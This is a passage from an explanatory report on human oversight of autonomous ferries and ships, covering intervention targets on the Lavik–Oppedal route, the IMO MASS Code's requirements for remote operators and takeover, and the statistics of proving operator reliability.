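The Lavik–Oppedal ferry route in western Norway should eventually show how people behave when intervening has a downside. But the four new ferries were late. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported in August that Fjord1 would start its contract on 1 September with conventional ferries and expected the new ones during the autumn. An earlier plan, reported in Shippax's *Steel cut ceremony marked the start of production*, scheduled automatic crossing and docking for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028.

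According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the contract also requires at least 10% of departures to take place without human intervention from 2027, as well as all departures on five consecutive days. By 2034, the requirements rise to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days.

Under the percentages, captains could still steer one departure in five even in 2034. The consecutive-day requirement is more demanding because a single intervention ends the run. In an invented example, a ferry makes 25 departures a day, one departure in 1,000 needs an intervention, and cautious captains intervene needlessly in another five per 1,000.

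| Interventions per 1,000 departures | Chance of five days without one | Chance of 20 days without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only when needed) | 88% | 61% |
| 6 (one needed, five needless) | 47% | 5% |

The company can presumably try again after a failed run, so the target is easier to meet than the last column suggests. But a captain who feels uneasy on the nineteenth day has a strong reason to wait a little longer before taking control.

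Penalties could also do some good by giving the company a reason to fix whatever makes captains uneasy, such as a turn that comes later than they would like. No one knows which effect will be stronger. Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, a professor of design who studies remote control rooms, are warning about a likely effect they have not measured. Researchers could test the warning before 2034 by paying simulator participants a bonus and, for a randomly chosen half, deducting part of it each time they intervene.

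Long runs without intervention also give operators less chance to practise steering by hand. Alsos warns that operators who don't do this regularly lose the skill. Kongsberg's *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI* reports that when automatic crossings began on the ferry in 2020, its operator planned to require regular manual crossings for this reason. A Lavik–Oppedal captain could practise on the departures outside the target, but not during the 20 days.

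Schedules and costs put less obvious pressure on crews and companies. Aalberg says that ferry crews already sometimes speed up slightly to keep to their contract's timetable. One company that operates ships remotely told Man and Persson that its business depended largely on saving crew costs, which it estimated at 50% to 60% of operating costs on short routes. As long as regulators require a crew aboard, the company pays for both the crew and the control centre. That gives it a reason to assign more ships to each operator as soon as the rules allow, whatever the evidence on workload.

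### What an override log leaves out

To compare operators in service with those in simulators, researchers would need to know how many crossings the automation steered, how many alarms sounded and how many were false. They would also need the time and reason for each intervention, and a record of near misses. The Lavik–Oppedal log should supply some of this if the Norwegian authorities publish it.

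Even a complete log of overrides would omit the failures that nobody noticed. Suppose captains intervened in 50 of 5,000 crossings, and experts who replayed those 50 decided that ten of the interventions were necessary. That gives ten hits and 40 false alarms, but sensitivity also depends on how many of the other 4,950 crossings needed an intervention. If ten did, the captains caught only half of the failures.

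If experts replayed 200 of the uneventful crossings, chosen at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the sample included none of those ten. They would do better to start with crossings on which another vessel came unusually close, although they would then miss cases where the system overlooked a boat that happened to turn away before coming close.

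## The IMO code for autonomous ships and the evidence it calls for

A company that wants to operate an autonomous ship has to convince the flag state (the country where it registers the ship) that the ship is safe. In May 2026 IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) for this purpose and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The code is not mandatory, so its provisions describe what owners and flag states "should" do.

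According to Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships*, the Code applies to large cargo ships that trade internationally and will stay voluntary for at least two years. Most of the ships in the previous section fall outside it because they carry passengers or sail only in domestic waters.

### Operators and control centres

Under the Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work from a remote operation centre only if nobody is aboard. An owner who follows the Code therefore can't move the master ashore and leave an engineer on the ship.

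Operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override them. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task. This is a demanding standard, given that 31% of participants in the Trondheim experiment took control too late.

The Code sets no limit on the number of ships per operator. Instead, it requires a centre to have a certificate and a staffing document for each ship it operates, and an overall plan for keeping watch if it operates several. If the centre adds a second ship, the flag state may have to review the original approval. This caution seems right, because the experiments described earlier don't support any particular limit.

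The provisions on transferring control between ship and shore are more definite. It should be possible to control the ship from only one place at a time, and displays aboard and ashore should show where control lies. A new master should have enough time to build situational awareness before taking responsibility. Clear displays would help with the confusion over authority that Man and Persson found in working centres.

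Remote operators should meet at least the qualification standards of the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) and should have extra training in remote operation. The gamers in Trondheim would not qualify without a seafarer's certificate, even if they steered well. But the Code contains no syllabus or minimum hours for the extra training. IMO plans to write guidance on training first and mandatory standards later, according to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

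The Code is brief on human-centred design. Designers should take account of users' characteristics, competence, tasks and working environment. Software should be transparent and explainable, and one situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. This last provision would help the ferry engineers who said a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms.

The Code includes no test of whether a display helps operators catch the system's mistakes. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human–automation interaction, but the committee postponed the subject until states have more experience with the Code. The Cook Islands also complained that the draft gave the human element too little consideration.

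### How an owner wins approval

The approval process has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The owner begins with a "concept of operations", which describes what the ship will do, which tasks people will perform and the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. These conditions might include a maximum wave height or a limit on nearby traffic.

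The owner then assesses the risks and agrees with the flag state on criteria for judging the ship and a plan for testing it. If the tests succeed, the flag state or an organisation it recognises issues the certificate. Surveyors then inspect the ship regularly, and the owner must repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment if the concept of operations changes.

The code's general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". This is reasonable but hard to apply to operators, because nobody has measured how reliably officers on conventional ships notice failures. In Chan's experiments, 70% of participants missed a compass fault on an ordinary simulated bridge. An owner whose remote operators missed the same fault 60% of the time could argue that they exceeded the conventional standard.

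### Showing that an operator can regain control in time

The Code sets separate requirements for the override that lets an operator take control and for the operator's readiness to use it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, which engineers can test by pressing the button. The operator should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility. This is much harder to test, and the Code does not define "ample time" in seconds or minutes.

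An owner would therefore have to propose a figure. The owner might promise, in the concept of operations, at least 5 minutes between an alert and the last safe moment to turn. Nine of the 47 captains in Wróbel's survey said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency. The owner could then support this figure with simulator tests, sea trials and service records.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can miss | Its role under the Code |
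|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator test | How long many operators take to understand and correct the same dangerous failure | The effects of boredom, real danger and months of trouble-free work | Recommended before a full-scale test, but no replacement for one |
| Sea trial | Whether the override, cameras and data link work on the real ship, and how a few operators use them | Dangerous failures, which nobody can safely stage | Part of the testing before final approval |
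| Service records | How often and how quickly operators take control in ordinary work | Failures that nobody noticed | Logs for the flag state and investigators, and records for surveyors to inspect |

Simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing", but a flag state may issue a provisional certificate after reviewing simulation results and tests of individual systems. The certificate lets the ship begin operating in a set area for a set period while full-scale testing continues.

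These provisions mainly concern machines, however. The IMO recommends simulation to verify the control system before a full-scale test. The main provision for people is that remote operators should take part in validation "in real-case scenarios" before certification. The provision doesn't specify how many operators should take part or what failures they should face. It's unclear whether a simulator run based on a real encounter would count as a real-case scenario.

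This matters most when the operator has to take over without an alarm. If the ship leaves the conditions it was approved for, it should enter a predefined "fallback state", such as holding its position, and notify the operator. This helps when the system recognises the problem, but if it has missed a fishing boat, nothing may trigger the fallback state or an alarm.

A test of handovers alone would not cover this danger. The test plan should include "incorrect and unexpected inputs", which gives a flag state good grounds to ask for simulator runs in which the sensors miss a boat, but the Code doesn't explicitly call for such runs.

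Sea trials have a different weakness. The owner should add further protection during testing, for instance by using a different mode of operation from the final one. Having a crew aboard would be sensible, but a remote operator who knows that a captain is standing by may respond differently from one who is the ship's only safeguard.

Service records could correct these errors, but only after the ship is in service. The logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions. However, owners need to keep them for only 30 days, while routine surveys are annual. Unless the owner keeps them longer, a surveyor reviewing a year of interventions might find detailed logs for only the last month.

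### How many clean runs are enough

The rule used earlier for ships in service also applies to tests of operators. Suppose operators fail to take control in time with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

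The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

If a test had 56 runs, as the Storfjorden experiment did, and operators needed to take control in every run and always did so in time, the upper limit on their failure rate would be 3/56, or about 5%. A group that fails one time in 20 would still have about a 6% chance of completing the test without a failure.

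| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Simulator time at 15 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |

The runs in the last row would take more than ten months of continuous simulator use. If a single operator failed in any of them, the owner would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Waiting for real failures at sea would take much longer.

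Even these figures are too low if the same people each do many runs. The correction used earlier for Storfjorden, with the same invented correlation, raises the upper limit for 56 clean runs from 5% to about 13%. The calculation also cannot show whether operators would do as well at sea as in the simulator.

However, an owner may not need to prove such a low rate for operators alone. Suppose the flag state allows the system and the operator to fail together in at most one encounter in 10,000. If the system needs help in at most one encounter in 1,000, the operator can fail in up to a tenth of those. Thirty clean runs would support the claim about the operator, and 3,000 clean encounters would support the claim about the system. Computers can simulate the 3,000 encounters without any people.

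The problem is manageable only if researchers can test operators in encounters like those the system fails to handle, which may also be the hardest for people. If the system handles all 3,000 simulated encounters, researchers will have no examples of its failures to show the operators and will have to guess what those failures look like.

### Gathering experience before a mandatory code

IMO intends to replace the voluntary code with a mandatory one after an "experience-building phase" in which states learn how the current version works. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives most of the timetable.

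| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary code takes effect |
| 14 to 18 December 2026 | The safety committee is due to work on a framework for gathering experience |
| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code, using the results |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

Several delegations called the 2030 and 2032 dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept the earlier dates but accepted that it might have to revise them.

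The experience-building phase has no agreed reporting duties yet. In May the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework, so IMO deferred the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data repository to the December meeting. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data collection with strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making the work too burdensome, especially for developing countries.

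What IMO can learn will depend largely on what states report. If they report only accidents, IMO will have the same gap in its evidence as accident investigators, so a useful template would also cover uneventful voyages, alarms and interventions.

Pooling the data would help, but not enough to measure very rare failures by 2028. If 20 ships each made 130 voyages a year, roughly Yara Birkeland's pace, and had no failures in two years, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one voyage in 1,700. Even that assumes that the ships and their software are similar enough to count together, and that the software doesn't change much during that time.

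### Goals without a fixed standard of proof

The best argument for a goal-based code is that ships and their operators' jobs differ too much for one set of numbers. Twenty seconds may be enough to stop a small ferry at 3 knots but far too short to turn a loaded bulk carrier, so a fixed takeover time would be either too short for the carrier or needlessly long for the ferry. A fixed time could also go out of date quickly, or discourage an owner from designing a ship that waits safely until the operator is ready.

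The industry's plans vary too. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully uncrewed ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them. Classification societies can issue certificates for flag states, so they have a commercial interest in a workable code, but Kei's point about variety is sound.

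The drawback of this flexibility is that each flag state decides how much proof is enough. One might accept 30 successful simulator runs as evidence of "ample time", while another might demand 3,000 and a long sea trial. Flag states can also waive chapters of the Code that set specific goals, or agree to a different approval process. Owners can choose where to register their ships, so a strict flag state may lose business to a lenient one.

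Differences in expertise could have the same effect even if no authority wants to be lenient. Delegates in May noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee these ships. In a separate debate on alternative fuels at the same meeting, one view was that the effectiveness of non-mandatory guidelines depends on how rigorously authorities apply them. That seems equally true of the code for autonomous ships.

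Other countries may not accept every flag state's judgement. One delegation reiterated its country's right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. But the certificate would give that country's inspectors little help in judging the evidence. The attached record lists the ship's functions, limits and approved control centres, but has no entry for the number of test runs or how many operators failed, so two ships could carry the same certificate after very different tests.

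A mandatory code could keep the flexible goals and still make the evidence easier to compare. An owner could choose the takeover time and the acceptable failure rate for a particular ship, but the record would have to state both, along with the number of runs and operators and the failures the operators faced. An inspector who saw "56 runs, no failures" would then know that a failure rate of 5% was still possible.
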